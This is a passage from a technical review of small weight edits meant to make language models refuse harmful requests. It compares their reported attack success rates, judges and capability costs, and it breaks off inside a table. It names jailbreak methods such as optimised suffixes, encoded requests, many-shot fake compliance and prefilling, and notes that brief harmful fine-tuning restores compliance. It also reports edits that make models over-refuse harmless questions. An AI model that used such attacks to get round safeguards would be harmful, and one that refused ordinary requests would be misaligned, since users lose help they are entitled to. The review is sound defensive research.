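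These figures come from a keyword rule that looks for refusal phrases, which the model learns to write from its training data. A response that apologized and then gave the harmful instructions could count as safe.

The keyword rule also inflates the ASR measured before training. Zhao and colleagues report that the base version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model answered 100% of direct harmful requests, while Qi and colleagues report 41.2% for the same model. The prompts differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the scoring. A base model often rambles or continues the question instead of answering it, and the keyword rule counts that as compliance. Qi and colleagues have GPT-4o score each response from 1 to 5 and count only a 5, full compliance, as a success. This undercounts harmful responses, because one that contains explicitly prohibited content but doesn't quite do what the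 user asked gets a 4 and counts as safe. SN-Tune reduced the base model's average ASR from 100% to 13.5%, but some of that drop must come from refusals replacing incoherent text.

For SET, the results table in Qi and colleagues' paper shows ASR on HarmBench falling from 41.2% to 5.2% on the Llama 3 base model after training on CB-Safety. Their text gives 9.1% for what appears to be the same experiment, with the same model, benchmark, training set and edited fraction. The table and text also disagree on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, with 4.1% in the table and 10.1% in the text. The table lists 10.1% as that model's result on WildJailbreak, a harder collection of disguised requests, so the figure in the text may come from the wrong column. The 9.1% matches none of the table's results for Llama 3. SET beats the smaller baselines with either set of numbers, but its gap from full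 fine-tuning on Llama 3 is 1.2 points using the table's figure and 5.1 using the text's.

Some of the rates in the table are also puzzling. Qi and colleagues use 400 HarmBench prompts, so a single run can only give multiples of 0.25% and could not produce printed rates such as 7.4% and 4.1%. These could be averages over several runs, but the paper doesn't mention repeated runs. Full fine-tuning is safer than SET in all twelve comparisons, by between 1.2 and 1.6 points, which is a surprisingly steady gap for separate training runs. A developer who wants to rely on the exact numbers should rerun the experiment with the code that Qi and colleagues released.

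*NeST* reports the largest evaluation. It trained ten models using only plainly worded harmful requests, then tested them on 1,000 disguised ones from WildJailbreak. The average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 44.5% to 1.1%, nearly the same as the 1.0% reached by full fine-tuning. On JailBreakV-28k, a separate collection of jailbreaks, the average ASR fell from 38.7% to 1.5%.

SafeTuning uses a smaller test of 100 harmful requests and four attacks on two 7-billion-parameter chat models. The most effective attack searches at random for a suffix that makes the model comply. Its success rate, again measured by a keyword rule, fell from 95% to 13% on Vicuna and from 69% to 1% on Llama 2.

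### Selection or training data?

These drops reflect both the selection and the refusal training. Qi and colleagues provide the most useful comparison for separating the two effects. The table shows their results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model after training on CB-Safety.

| Method | ASR on HarmBench (%) | ASR on WildJailbreak (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.2 | 62.5 |
| Random 1% of weights | 32.7 | 55.1 |
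| LoRA, rank 64 | 18.4 | 38.6 |
| SN-Tune, rerun at 1% | 17.0 | 36.9 |
| SafeLoRA | 13.6 | 30.9 |
| SET, 1% | 5.2 | 14.3 |
| Full fine-tuning | 4.0 | 12.9 |

On HarmBench, training a random 1% of the weights lowers the attack success rate by 8.5 points, about a quarter of the 36.0-point reduction from SET. Across the three models, two training sets and two benchmarks, this share ranges from 15% to 24%. SET also beats SafeLoRA, even though SafeLoRA uses a model that is already safe. SafeLoRA restricts a LoRA update to directions taken from the difference between the official safety-trained model and the base model.

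The selection appears to account for most of the gain in these experiments, but all the runs are short and the learning rates may favour SET. If every weight moves about the same distance, training a random 1% of them should have very roughly a hundredth of the first-order effect of training them all, so it isn't surprising that the random selection achieves little in 100 steps. It might catch up with larger steps or more of them. LoRA's learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ is low by common practice, and LoRA also starts slowly because its update $BA$ is zero at first. Qi and colleagues give only one learning rate for each method, so it is unclear how close a well-tuned baseline would come to SET.

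*NeST* provides some evidence for that worry. It also tests LoRA at rank one, the smallest possible rank, trained on the same 20,000 examples for the same five epochs. LoRA doesn't select safety neurons, yet it reduced the average ASR from 44.5% to 7.6%, 85% of the drop that NeST achieved.

The judge also affects this comparison. The main judge in *NeST* is Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier. With a second classifier, Llama Guard 3, the average ASR was 17.0% without training, 4.4% with LoRA and 3.9% with NeST. LoRA did better than NeST on four of the ten models. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, Qwen3Guard gives LoRA 19.2% and NeST 0.6%, whereas Llama Guard gives LoRA 1.9% and NeST 8.1%. (The LoRA runs may not have been set up alike either. The listed number of trained parameters rises from 0.5 million on this model to 18.8 million on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, far more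 than the difference in size would explain at rank one.)

Good selection may mostly make safety training faster, which would reconcile the two papers. In 100 steps, training the chosen weights improves safety much more than training random ones or a LoRA update. After tens of thousands of examples, a LoRA update that ignores the safety neurons also achieves most of the improvement. This reading is tentative because the papers use different models, judges and LoRA ranks, and *NeST* has no run with random neurons, which would test it more directly. If it is right, a developer with little data and time would have more reason to select carefully than one who can train for longer.

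The choice of training data also affects safety. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, SET reached an ASR of 7.2% on HarmBench with CB-Safety and 20.3% with R1-Safety. LoRA's ASRs were higher, at 31.8% and 44.9%, but also differed by about 13 points. The plain refusals in CB-Safety may be easier to learn in 100 steps than the long explanations in R1-Safety, in which case the gap could shrink with more training.

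The reruns of SN-Tune are hard to interpret. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, it does slightly better than LoRA. In *NeST*, its average ASR is 50.4%, compared with 44.5% for the unedited models, and it does worse than no training on seven of the ten models. Training on refusals shouldn't make a model comply more often, so the rerun may have had a faulty set-up, or the edited models may have written damaged text that Qwen3Guard labelled unsafe. With Llama Guard as the judge, the same edited models average 11.2%, below the unedited models' 17.0%. *NeST* doesn't give the rerun's learning rate or amount of data, so the rerun is weak evidence against the original result.

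### Harmless examples in the training data

SN-Tune, SET and SafeTuning train only on responses to harmful requests. A model that refused every prompt would fit this data perfectly, because the loss does not penalize refusing harmless requests, such as a question about cooking. Developers prevent such blanket refusal by changing few weights, taking small steps and stopping early.

When Zhao and colleagues went beyond those limits by training the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model for ten epochs instead of one, both the ASR and the average capability score fell to 0. Random guessing would have answered about a quarter of the questions correctly on two of the three capability tests, which are multiple choice, and the keyword rule would have counted nonsense as a successful attack. So the model had most likely learned to refuse everything, including the test questions.

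The range of safe training settings seems narrow. With three epochs at a tenth of the usual learning rate, capability was only 6.8, compared with 31.6 for the recommended single epoch. This is strange because three passes with steps a tenth as large should move the weights less than one pass at the normal rate. Zhao and colleagues don't explain it. Anyone who copies the method should check capability on their own model, even if they use the published settings.

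To see how harmless examples help, let $g_h$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful requests and $g_b$ the gradient of the loss on harmless ones, both limited to the selected weights. A step on harmful requests alone changes the harmless loss by approximately

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_b\approx-\eta\,g_b\cdot g_h .$$

If the two gradients point in opposing directions, the dot product is negative and the harmless loss rises, so the model gets worse at answering ordinary questions. When the developer trains on both losses together, the change becomes

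$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_b\approx-\eta\left(g_b\cdot g_h+\lVert g_b\rVert^2\right).$$

The extra term always pushes the harmless loss down, so the loss rises only if the conflict between the gradients is larger than that term. Masking reduces the number of weights that contribute to the dot product, but doesn't make it zero, since harmless questions can use the same weights.

Of the four methods, only NeST trains on harmless examples, and the protection they give depends on their content. They come from Natural Reasoning, a large collection of reasoning questions that look very different from the harmful half of the data. A model could fit both halves by answering anything that resembles a reasoning problem and refusing other requests, without learning to tell harmful requests from harmless ones that only sound dangerous. Training on harmless requests that sound dangerous would teach that distinction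 more directly. *NeST* also includes no run without the harmless half, so it doesn't show how much those examples contributed.

SafeTuning uses harmless prompts at an earlier stage, to decide which neurons to leave alone. Zhao, Ke and Huang tested this step by training all the neurons in Llama 2 that respond to harmful prompts, including those that also respond to harmless ones. The random-search attack succeeded against this model 26% of the time, compared with 1% for SafeTuning and 69% for the unedited model.

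The damage to ordinary answers was more serious. When asked for haiku about deep learning, the model started normally and then repeated formatting markers from its chat template until the end of the response. A question about stainless steel and a request for a story about nuclear physics caused similar loops. Zhao, Ke and Huang give a few examples but no failure rate. They describe the run as following SN-Tune, but it isn't clear that it used SN-Tune's much gentler settings. Still, anyone who looked only at the ASR would have missed this damage and considered the safety edit moderately successful.

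### Capability and over-refusal

The four papers measure side effects in different ways, and none of them tests the edited models on harmless requests that sound harmful.

| Method | Usefulness before and after | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| SN-Tune, Llama3-8B-Instruct | MMLU 65.2 → 67.3; ARC-Challenge 73.7 → 74.9; GSM8K 63.2 → 69.6 | No test |
| SET, two instruction-tuned models | Close to unedited on GSM8K, MMLU and HumanEval (chart only) | No test |
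| NeST, average | GSM8K 61.2 → 60.3; ARC 74.0 → 69.1; MMLU 60.9 → 57.2 | 0.9% of harmless reasoning questions |
| SafeTuning | AlpacaEval win rate: Vicuna 61.5 → 54.1; Llama 2 58.6 → 60.0 | No separate test |

MMLU contains multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, ARC has school science questions, GSM8K has arithmetic word problems and HumanEval has programming tasks. AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge whether the tested model's answers to ordinary requests are better than those of an older reference model.

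Two of the average capability scores reported by Zhao and colleagues don't match the individual scores in their table. For Llama3-8B-Instruct after SN-Tune, they report an average of 68.4, but the three scores average 70.6. For the unedited Mistral base model, they report 62.0, but the scores average 64.5, so the apparent improvement of 3.4 points on that model is really 0.9. The first error makes SN-Tune look worse and the second makes it look better, but neither changes the conclusion that capability held up on these tests.

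The improvement on arithmetic is somewhat doubtful, though, because training on fifty refusals is unlikely to teach a model mathematics. Elsewhere in the same paper, the unedited Llama3-8B-Instruct scores 75.9 on GSM8K instead of 63.2, a difference twice as large as the gain from SN-Tune. The prompt format or the method of extracting answers probably affects the score more than the edit does.

For SET, Qi and colleagues compare the capabilities of the edited models with those of unedited models and fully fine-tuned ones, which lose noticeable accuracy on GSM8K. These comparisons use instruction-tuned models, whereas the safety results are for base models, so the paper never shows a large safety gain and preserved capability in the same edited model. It also gives no capability results for LoRA or random selection. This is an important gap in the case for selecting weights, because a developer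 who could get similar safety from LoRA would choose selection mainly in the hope of fewer side effects.

*NeST* describes its losses as minor, but average scores fall by 4.9 points on ARC and 3.7 on MMLU, even though harmless reasoning questions made up half of the training data. The paper argues that benchmark scores would have dropped if the model were refusing too much, since a refusal counts as a wrong answer. That argument rules out little more than widespread refusal of exam questions. The separate over-refusal test used 500 questions from Natural Reasoning, which also supplied the harmless training examples, so a low refusal rate was to be expected. The test would not detect a model that had learned to refuse anything unlike a reasoning question.

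SafeTuning's win rate reflects ordinary use more closely, because a model that refused a normal request would usually lose the comparison. Zhao, Ke and Huang describe the effect on usefulness as negligible, which fits Llama 2, but Vicuna's win rate fell by 7.4 points. Some of that drop could be chance, because the test used only 200 prompts. The win rate alone also doesn't show whether the edited Vicuna refused more often or wrote worse answers.

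## Deleting or rewriting weights without training

A developer can also change the selected weights without training them, by setting them to zero, computing new values from a formula or copying values from a safer model. These edits are quick, but they make the whole change at once, whereas training moves the weights in small steps and the developer can stop early.

### Deleting weights that favour harmful answers

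Orgad and colleagues score each weight by how much it helps the model write harmful responses. Like SNIP, they multiply the weight by its gradient, but they keep the sign:

$$I(W_{ij})=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial W_{ij}}\right].$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the loss on a harmful response. Setting the weight to zero changes the loss by about $-I$. If a weight of 0.2 has a gradient of −3, its score is −0.6, so deleting it raises the loss by about 0.6 and makes the harmful response less likely. If the gradient were +3, deleting the weight would make the harmful response more likely, but SNIP would score both cases the same.

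The average keeps the signs, so a weight that helps produce some harmful responses and hinders others gets a score near zero. The method therefore favours weights that help produce most of the harmful responses in the dataset.

To obtain those responses, Orgad and colleagues disabled each model's refusals and had it answer 412 AdvBench requests. They also scored the weights on 412 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public training set, this time ignoring the sign of the scores. They then set to zero the fraction $q$ of weights that most favour harmful responses, except any in the top fraction $p$ for ordinary instructions. To choose $p$ and $q$, they tried several settings on another 100 AdvBench requests. Among the settings with an average StrongREJECT score below 0.1, they kept the one with the best accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. If none scored below 0.1, they took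 the safest one that kept the relative loss of accuracy within 10%.

For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, $q$ is 0.004% and $p$ is 0.07%. According to the paper, its edits delete about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights, so the exclusion step must have removed about three quarters or more of the Llama candidates. If the two rankings were unrelated, it would have removed fewer than one in a thousand. Most of the Llama weights that matter most to harmful answers therefore also matter to ordinary ones, and the "distinct mechanism" in the paper's title refers to the weights that remain after the exclusion. For the two Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the same arithmetic implies that the step removed at most about half of the candidates.

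### How far harmful answers fell

The main tests use 150 requests from a separate collection, HEx-PHI. They cover malware, physical harm, privacy violations, hate speech and adult content. The table gives average StrongREJECT scores before and after the edit under four kinds of attack. In the last row, the requests come from HarmBench and only the most harmful of three attempts counts.

| Attack | Llama 3.1, 8B | Qwen2.5, 14B | Qwen2.5, 32B |
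|---|---|---|---|
| Translation plus role-play instructions | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| Optimised suffix | 0.281 → 0.002 | Attack failed | Attack failed |
| Encoded request | Model can't decode it | 0.139 → 0.016 | 0.112 → 0.027 |
| 256 invented examples of compliance | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |

Most of these drops are very large, but the edited Llama model remained vulnerable to long prompts full of invented examples. With 16 examples, it scored 0.245, slightly above the unedited model's 0.218.

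The hardest test disables refusals and adds prefilling (supplying the opening of a compliant answer), so it measures whether the model can still write the harmful content. On HEx-PHI, Llama's score under this attack fell from 0.67 to 0.35, and the edited Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46. The reduction was much larger on the 100 AdvBench requests used to tune the edit, where edits that lowered TriviaQA accuracy by at most 10 points cut the score by 92% to 97% on the three models. The settings may differ between the two tests, because the AdvBench figures use the best edit within each allowed loss of accuracy. AdvBench also supplied the requests used to select the weights, so I expect the HEx-PHI results to be a better guide to new requests.

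Orgad and colleagues found that deleting weights selected using one type of harmful request also reduced other types of harm. For example, deleting weights selected using only malware requests substantially reduced hate speech, instructions for physical harm and adult content. When selecting weights, they excluded any request that also involved the type of harm they planned to test. The effect held for almost all pairs of categories, so a developer doesn't need examples of every kind of harm. But because different types of harm share weights, it is hard to remove one kind of harmful answer without affecting others.

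In another control, the researchers deleted the next-ranked weights instead of the top ones. This also reduced harmful answers, but by less, and on Llama it damaged instruction following more. The selected weights were spread widely through the model. Deleting only those in the best block of eight consecutive Llama layers left the score at 0.61, close to the unedited 0.67. By contrast, the researchers could disable refusals almost completely by deleting weights in five to seven consecutive layers.

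### Side effects of the deletion

Orgad and colleagues tested the edited models on 17 benchmarks covering factual knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming, instruction following and general helpfulness. Most scores changed little, but some fell modestly, by enough for a developer to notice. On TriviaQA, accuracy fell from 68% to 64% for Llama and from 69% to 65% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Their average accuracy on a set of reasoning and language tests fell by 5 and 4 points respectively.

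The largest drop was in instruction following, where the edited models were more cautious and often refused harmless requests. Some of the deleted weights must normally suppress refusals.

To see where this caution appeared, they generated harmless questions about financial advice, a subject close to requests that models learn to refuse, such as help with insider trading. Llama's refusal rate rose from 2.3% to 70.1%, and the share of questions that received a long answer fell from 86.4% to 12.1%. The Qwen models refused at most 1.4% of the questions, but they often apologized before answering, which neither had done before the edit. The 14-billion-parameter model did so 73.0% of the time and the 32-billion-parameter model 45.9%. The answers also became slightly less coherent.

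Llama also had the largest share of candidate weights that mattered for following ordinary instructions. That may be why it suffered most, but three models are too few to tell.

The edited models also refused more questions about harm. When asked to explain why a request was harmful, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model refused 99% of the time, up from 1%, and Llama refused every time, up from 50%. When asked whether a request was harmful, the Qwen model refused 91% of the time, up from almost never. Orgad and colleagues argue that the models can still explain and detect harm, because they usually did so when the researchers supplied the opening of an answer. But even then, Llama called 32% of harmless requests harmful, compared with 2% before the edit. For content moderation, these failures would be at least as serious as the loss on TriviaQA.

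### When harmful answers can be separated from useful ones

To check whether any ability could be removed this neatly, Orgad and colleagues applied the same procedure to factual knowledge, selecting weights with 1,000 TriviaQA questions. As they deleted more of these weights, factual accuracy and harmful answers declined roughly together. They take this as evidence that the separation is a property of harmful answers and doesn't simply come from the method.

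The comparison is not fully symmetrical, though. Specific harmful answers require facts, and StrongREJECT gives higher scores to specific answers, so a model that loses factual knowledge should score as less harmful. But a model can lose its willingness or ability to write harmful answers and still correctly state who won a war. The control does show that the method can fail to separate two abilities, but it isn't strong evidence that harmful answers are organised in an unusual way.

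Under prefilling alone, the best edit that lowered TriviaQA accuracy by at most 5 points cut the harmfulness score by 92.2% in the safety-trained Llama 3.1 model, but by only 47.5% in the base version. The base Qwen models are an exception, with cuts of over 93%, but at least 40% of their unedited responses already contained refusals or warnings. Their pre-training data may have included such text.

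Published checkpoints from each training stage of OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, show when the change happens. Orgad and colleagues disabled refusals, added prefilling and allowed a loss of 10 points on TriviaQA. Deletion reduced harmfulness by 38.5% after training on example responses, and by 94.1% after the next stage, which trains the model to prefer some responses over others. In a Mistral model with instruction training but no explicit safety training, the reduction was 39.7%. The researchers conclude that safety training probably causes the separation, but acknowledge that they didn't control the training themselves.

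The effect of deletion also depends on model size. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the 1.5-billion-parameter version showed no useful separation, and the 7-billion-parameter version showed separation but with significant drawbacks. Deletion therefore seems best suited to fairly large models that have already had safety training, whereas the SET method of Qi and colleagues gave large gains on base models.

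### Harmful answers return with further training

Deletion doesn't remove the model's knowledge. When Orgad and colleagues trained the edited models on 30 harmful requests with harmful answers, the models largely recovered the ability to comply. Some of the recovered answers were formatted like harmful instructions but lacked usable detail, and a judge model rated them less useful to an attacker than answers from unedited models with the same training. StrongREJECT scores often didn't reflect this difference.

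Training on a harmless instruction dataset had a smaller effect. After this training, the edited Llama model scored 0.036 and the unedited one scored 0.300. The edited 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.153 and the unedited one scored 0.224, so much less of the edit's advantage remained.

### Turning activation directions into weight edits

Another approach starts from activation steering, which changes a model's internal vectors while it generates text. A developer averages these vectors over responses that show a behaviour and subtracts their average over responses that don't. Adding some of the resulting direction $v$ during generation encourages the behaviour. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) converts such directions into permanent changes to the weights.

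They edit the output matrices of individual attention heads (the parallel units that make up a layer's attention) and single columns of the matrix that shrinks the MLP's vector. For each of these components, with weights $W$, the update has rank one:

$$\Delta W=\lambda\,\hat v\,\hat k^{\top},\qquad \hat k=\frac{W^{\top}v}{\lVert W^{\top}v\rVert}.$$

Here $\hat v$ is $v$ scaled to length one, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. For an input $h$, this works out to

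$$\Delta W h=\frac{\lambda}{c}\,(\hat v\cdot Wh)\,\hat v,\qquad c=\lVert W^{\top}\hat v\rVert.$$

The bracket is the part of the component's original output that lies along the refusal direction. The edit multiplies that part by $1+\lambda/c$ and leaves the rest unchanged. If a component usually pushes towards refusal, $\lambda$ is positive and the edit strengthens the push. The edit weakens or reverses the push of a component that usually pushes away from refusal, because $\lambda$ is then negative.

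To set $\lambda$, Sun and colleagues compute $g$, the cosine between $v$ and the component's output for an average input. The strength is then

$$\lambda=\operatorname{sign}(g)\,\frac{\max(|g|-\rho\alpha,\,0)}{\rho(1-\alpha)},$$

where $\rho$ limits the overall size of the edit and $\alpha$ controls how many components it leaves untouched. With $\rho=0.2$ and $\alpha=0.8$, which are in the middle of the range they searched for the attention heads of Llama-2-7B-Chat, the cut-off is 0.16. A component with a cosine of 0.15 stays as it is. One with 0.2 gets a strength of 1, and one with 0.3 gets 3.5.

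For safety, the direction comes from comparing refusals of harmful requests with helpful answers to harmless ones. These responses differ in subject as well as in whether the model refuses, so the direction reflects both. An edit along it might make the model more cautious whenever a prompt sounds dangerous. Comparing refusals with compliant answers to the same harmful requests would avoid this problem.

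The table shows the main results. Safety is the average refusal rate under two attacks that add suffixes to harmful requests. Utility is the average accuracy on CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning), GSM8K and CodeMMLU (programming).

| Model | Safety (%) | Utility (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 66.6 → 97.0 | 51.8 → 35.7 | 48.3 → 26.9 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 49.9 → 88.2 | 35.5 → 28.0 | 24.1 → 18.9 |
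| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.9 → 98.2 | 76.6 → 76.0 | 86.1 → 85.0 |
| DREAM-7B | 51.5 → 88.0 | 33.8 → 18.8 | 15.2 → 0.6 |

On the 70-billion-parameter model, average utility fell by nearly a third and arithmetic accuracy by 44%, losses that few developers would accept in a chat model. Almost all of the safety gain was against one of the two attacks, since the unedited model already refused 98.5% of requests under the other. Activation steering at moderate strength raised safety only to 78.9% but kept utility at 48.1%.

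Some of the lost utility comes from how Sun and colleagues chose the settings. They discarded any that made the model write obvious nonsense, then ranked the rest by safety on a validation set. A developer could choose a weaker edit and probably keep more utility.

The vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B did far better. Its average score stayed stable, although it fell 4.1 points on CommonsenseQA and rose 3.2 on CodeMMLU. The edit almost eliminated the ability to solve arithmetic problems in DREAM-7B, which writes by filling in masked tokens over several rounds instead of from left to right. This result comes from a single run.

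Sun and colleagues also measured over-refusal with about 1,000 harmless prompts that sound harmful, a test missing from the four training papers. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 60.1% of them before the edit and 66.4% afterwards. Activation steering with about the same over-refusal (65.8%) reached a safety score of only 60.5%, compared with 88.1% for the edit. By this measure, the edit made the model much safer with only a modest rise in over-refusal. However, the unedited model already answered only about 40% of these harmless prompts, and the edit reduced that share by roughly a sixth.

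### Copying weights from a safer model

Fine-tuning a safe model for a new purpose can unintentionally weaken its safety. In *Decoupled Alignment for Robust Plug-and-Play Adaptation*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2024) try to repair such models with a method called DAPA. It transfers gate matrices from a safety-trained model in the same family. These matrices control how strongly each number in the MLP's expanded vector passes through.

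They chose gate matrices after an experiment on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They disrupted the model's internal vectors while it processed a harmful prompt, then restored them one at a time to see which brought back the original output. Vectors in the middle MLP layers had the most effect, particularly those connected to the gates. Sun and colleagues, however, found that attention heads mattered most to safety. Their method can't edit gate matrices, so the disagreement comes partly from what each method can change.

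Luo and colleagues choose which layers to transfer with delta debugging, a technique programmers use to find the smallest cause of a software fault. They split the candidate layers into two groups and test whether either group alone makes the model respond safely to a small set of harmful questions. If one does, they keep it and split again. If neither does, they try leaving out one group at a time, then move to smaller groups. The tests use only harmful questions, so the search can select layers that seriously damage the model's answers to ordinary questions.

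The edits change 6.26% of the weights on average and at most 8.11%. In Llama-2-7B, they change 3.25%, all in five layers. When the researchers varied the fraction on this model and a Chinese-language relative, they found that editing 3.25% of the weights made the models nearly as safe as they could get them.

The same approach had much worse side effects in some model families than in others. The table gives averages calculated from the 17 models' individual results. The safety column shows the share of 128 AdvBench requests that received a refusal or another acceptable response.

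| Family | Models | Safe responses (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 5 | 49.9 → 61.7 | 37.7 → 38.8 |
| Mistral | 7 | 29.3 → 40.7 | 53.9 → 54.4 |
| Gemma | 5 | 28.3 → 47.2 | 39.7 → 31.1 |

Gemma had the largest safety gain and the only large loss on MMLU, but its results varied widely. The standard 7-billion-parameter model gained 2.5 points on MMLU, while a fine-tuned version of it lost 12.9 and a fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter version lost 19.8. Luo and colleagues suggest that the smaller model has less spare capacity and that earlier fine-tuning made the larger one fragile.

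The best-known result is a safety gain of 51.4 points in the standard 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. But the model's MMLU score fell to 24.8%, about what guessing would achieve, and its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, tripled. The safety gain has little practical value if the model can no longer answer questions.

The published averages also contain errors. Luo and colleagues report an average safety gain of 14.4 points, but their individual results average 13.7, or 11.4 without that one Gemma model. Six of the safety rates before editing, including the Gemma model's 22.05%, can't come from a single run with 128 prompts because they don't correspond to a whole number of prompts.

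MMLU also misses some of the damage to the Llama 2 family. It showed no loss after the edit, but average accuracy fell from 51.5% to 44.5% on a set of general-knowledge questions and from 33.1% to 27.5% on questions about common misconceptions. (A third test, of social reasoning, seems to show an even larger drop, but three of its scores before editing are identical to those in the misconceptions column, so they may be copying errors.)

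Wang, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Model Surgery*, also edit a small subset of weights directly, using no more computation than running the model. They report that the edit cut toxic text by up to 90.0% on one benchmark and 49.2% on another while preserving general abilities. Toxicity tests measure abusive language, so they don't show whether a model will refuse a politely worded request for malware. In the comparison by Luo and colleagues, models edited with Model Surgery responded safely to 45% of harmful requests on average, and those edited with DAPA to 49%.

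### What the edited fraction predicts about the cost

Edits of very different sizes can lower test scores by similar amounts. Orgad and colleagues deleted at most about 0.001% of the weights, and scores on knowledge and reasoning tests fell by 4 or 5 points. NeST changed about 0.07%, at least 70 times as large a share, and scores on ARC and MMLU fell by similar amounts. Sun and colleagues adapted AlphaEdit, a method for rewriting individual facts, to change one MLP matrix in Llama-2-7B-Chat. That matrix holds about 0.7% of the model's weights, yet editing it raised safety by only 0.4 points and lowered utility by only 0.5.

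Edits of the same size can also have very different effects. As a control, Orgad and colleagues made matched random deletions, which changed neither safety nor utility. Size alone therefore doesn't determine whether an edit is harmful, even when the edit is as small as 0.001%.

The main problem is that the edited fraction doesn't measure how far each weight moves. Suppose one developer deletes 40,000 weights, each of size 0.1. The total distance, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes, is $0.1\times\sqrt{40{,}000}=20$. Another developer trains 80 million weights for 100 steps at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$, the settings Qi and colleagues used. AdamW would move each weight by roughly 0.002 at most, so the total distance would be at most about 18. The second edit changes 2,000 times as many weights but could move the model about as far.

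Knowing how far an edit moves the weights isn't enough to predict its effects, because direction matters too. Sun and colleagues tested three variants of their edit on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Two kept the same components and strengths but changed which inputs trigger the edit. One of these had nearly the same safety as the original (87.9%, compared with 88.2%) but lower utility (21.8%, compared with 28.0%). The other had higher utility (34.4%) but only 66.4% safety. The third variant edited the same number of components but distributed the strength differently, and both safety and utility were lower. The edited fraction wouldn't reveal any of these differences.

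The choice of model can matter more than any of this. Sun and colleagues found that similar values of $\rho$ worked best for Llama-2-70B-Chat and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but the first model lost 16.1 points of utility and the second lost 0.6. DAPA likewise preserved MMLU scores in some Gemma models and severely reduced them in others. A small loss on one model is therefore fairly weak evidence that an edit will do little damage to another.

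The fraction of weights edited is most useful for comparing versions of the same edit on the same model. When Orgad and colleagues deleted more weights, harmful answers usually fell steeply at first and then levelled off, while TriviaQA accuracy kept falling. A developer can use such a curve to stop before further deletions reduce accuracy by more than the drop in harmful answers justifies. An edit to a very small fraction of weights is also easy to distribute and undo, since the positions and original values of 40,000 weights fit in a file of a few hundred kilobytes.

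## Measuring the safety gain across seeds, decoding settings and judges

An attack success rate (ASR) is an estimate that usually changes slightly when a developer repeats the experiment. It can vary with the sample of prompts used to select the weights, the training seed, the seed for generating responses, the temperature and the judge. To measure the effect of one of these, the developer has to vary it while keeping the others fixed.

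*From Detection to Refusal* (Chu, Sun and Weng, 2026) has the most thorough checks of the papers on small safety edits. Its edit, which involves no training, starts by finding attention heads that react to a harmful word in the prompt, and heads and MLP neurons that push the model's internal vectors towards refusal. It then multiplies the output weights of the top 3% of heads by 2 and, in some models, those of the top 1% of neurons by 1.5. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, this would change at most about 0.6% of the weights.

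| Source of variation | What the developer must repeat | Who repeated it for a safety edit |
|---|---|---|
| Selection sample | Select weights with other prompts, make the edit again and test it | Orgad and colleagues, across types of harm; Chu and colleagues repeated the selection only |
| Training seed | Train the same weights again with another seed | Apparently nobody |
| Sampling seed | Generate new responses from the same edited model | Chu and colleagues, with five seeds |
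| Temperature | Generate responses at other temperatures | Apparently nobody |
| Judge | Score the same responses again | Chu and colleagues, with two models, a keyword rule and a person; *NeST*, with two classifiers |

How much of the experiment to repeat depends on the claim. A developer who plans to release one edited model needs to know how that model behaves, not how a model trained with another seed would behave. Someone who claims a method works has to repeat the selection and any training.

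### Sampling error from a limited set of prompts

A benchmark contains only some of the harmful requests that people could send. If a model fulfils a share $p$ of $n$ independent prompts, the standard error of its ASR is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 400 prompts and an attack success rate of 10%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.1\times0.9/400}=0.015$, or 1.5 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 7% to 13%.

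The main safety gains are much larger than this. In Qi and colleagues' test of the Llama 3 base model on 400 HarmBench prompts, SET beat training on random weights by 27.5 points. If the two results are treated as independent, the standard error of that gap is about 2.6 points. But the gap between SET and full fine-tuning is only 1.2 points, with a standard error of 1.5, so we can't tell from that comparison alone which is safer. Smaller tests are less precise. The most effective attack against SafeTuning on Llama 2 succeeded on one of 100 requests, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 5%.

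Generating new responses to the same prompts doesn't reveal this error. If 36 of 400 prompts always succeed, eight succeed half the time and the rest never do, the average ASR is 10%, but repeated runs would differ by only about 0.35 points because only eight prompts can change outcome. The spread between runs would make the result look more than four times as precise as it is for new prompts. The same problem probably affects Chu and colleagues' test of an edited Mistral model on 100 attack prompts under five generation seeds. The model's safety rate, the share of responses judged safe, was 95.0% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, but the standard error from having only 100 prompts is about 2.2 points.

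Even the larger figure covers only new prompts of the same kind. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on arithmetic problems and tested it on four collections of harmful requests. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers much less often than the original on one collection and more often on another.

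### Decision flips across seeds and temperatures

A decision flip occurs when a model switches between refusing, partly complying and complying with the same prompt under a different seed or temperature. Larsen (December 2025, revised October 2026) counted these flips in four models without safety edits, each with 7 to 12 billion parameters. He sent each model 876 plainly worded harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, at four temperatures with five seeds each, and had Claude 3.5 Haiku label all 70,080 responses. The table shows the percentage of prompts with at least one flip.

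| Model | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 | All 20 settings |
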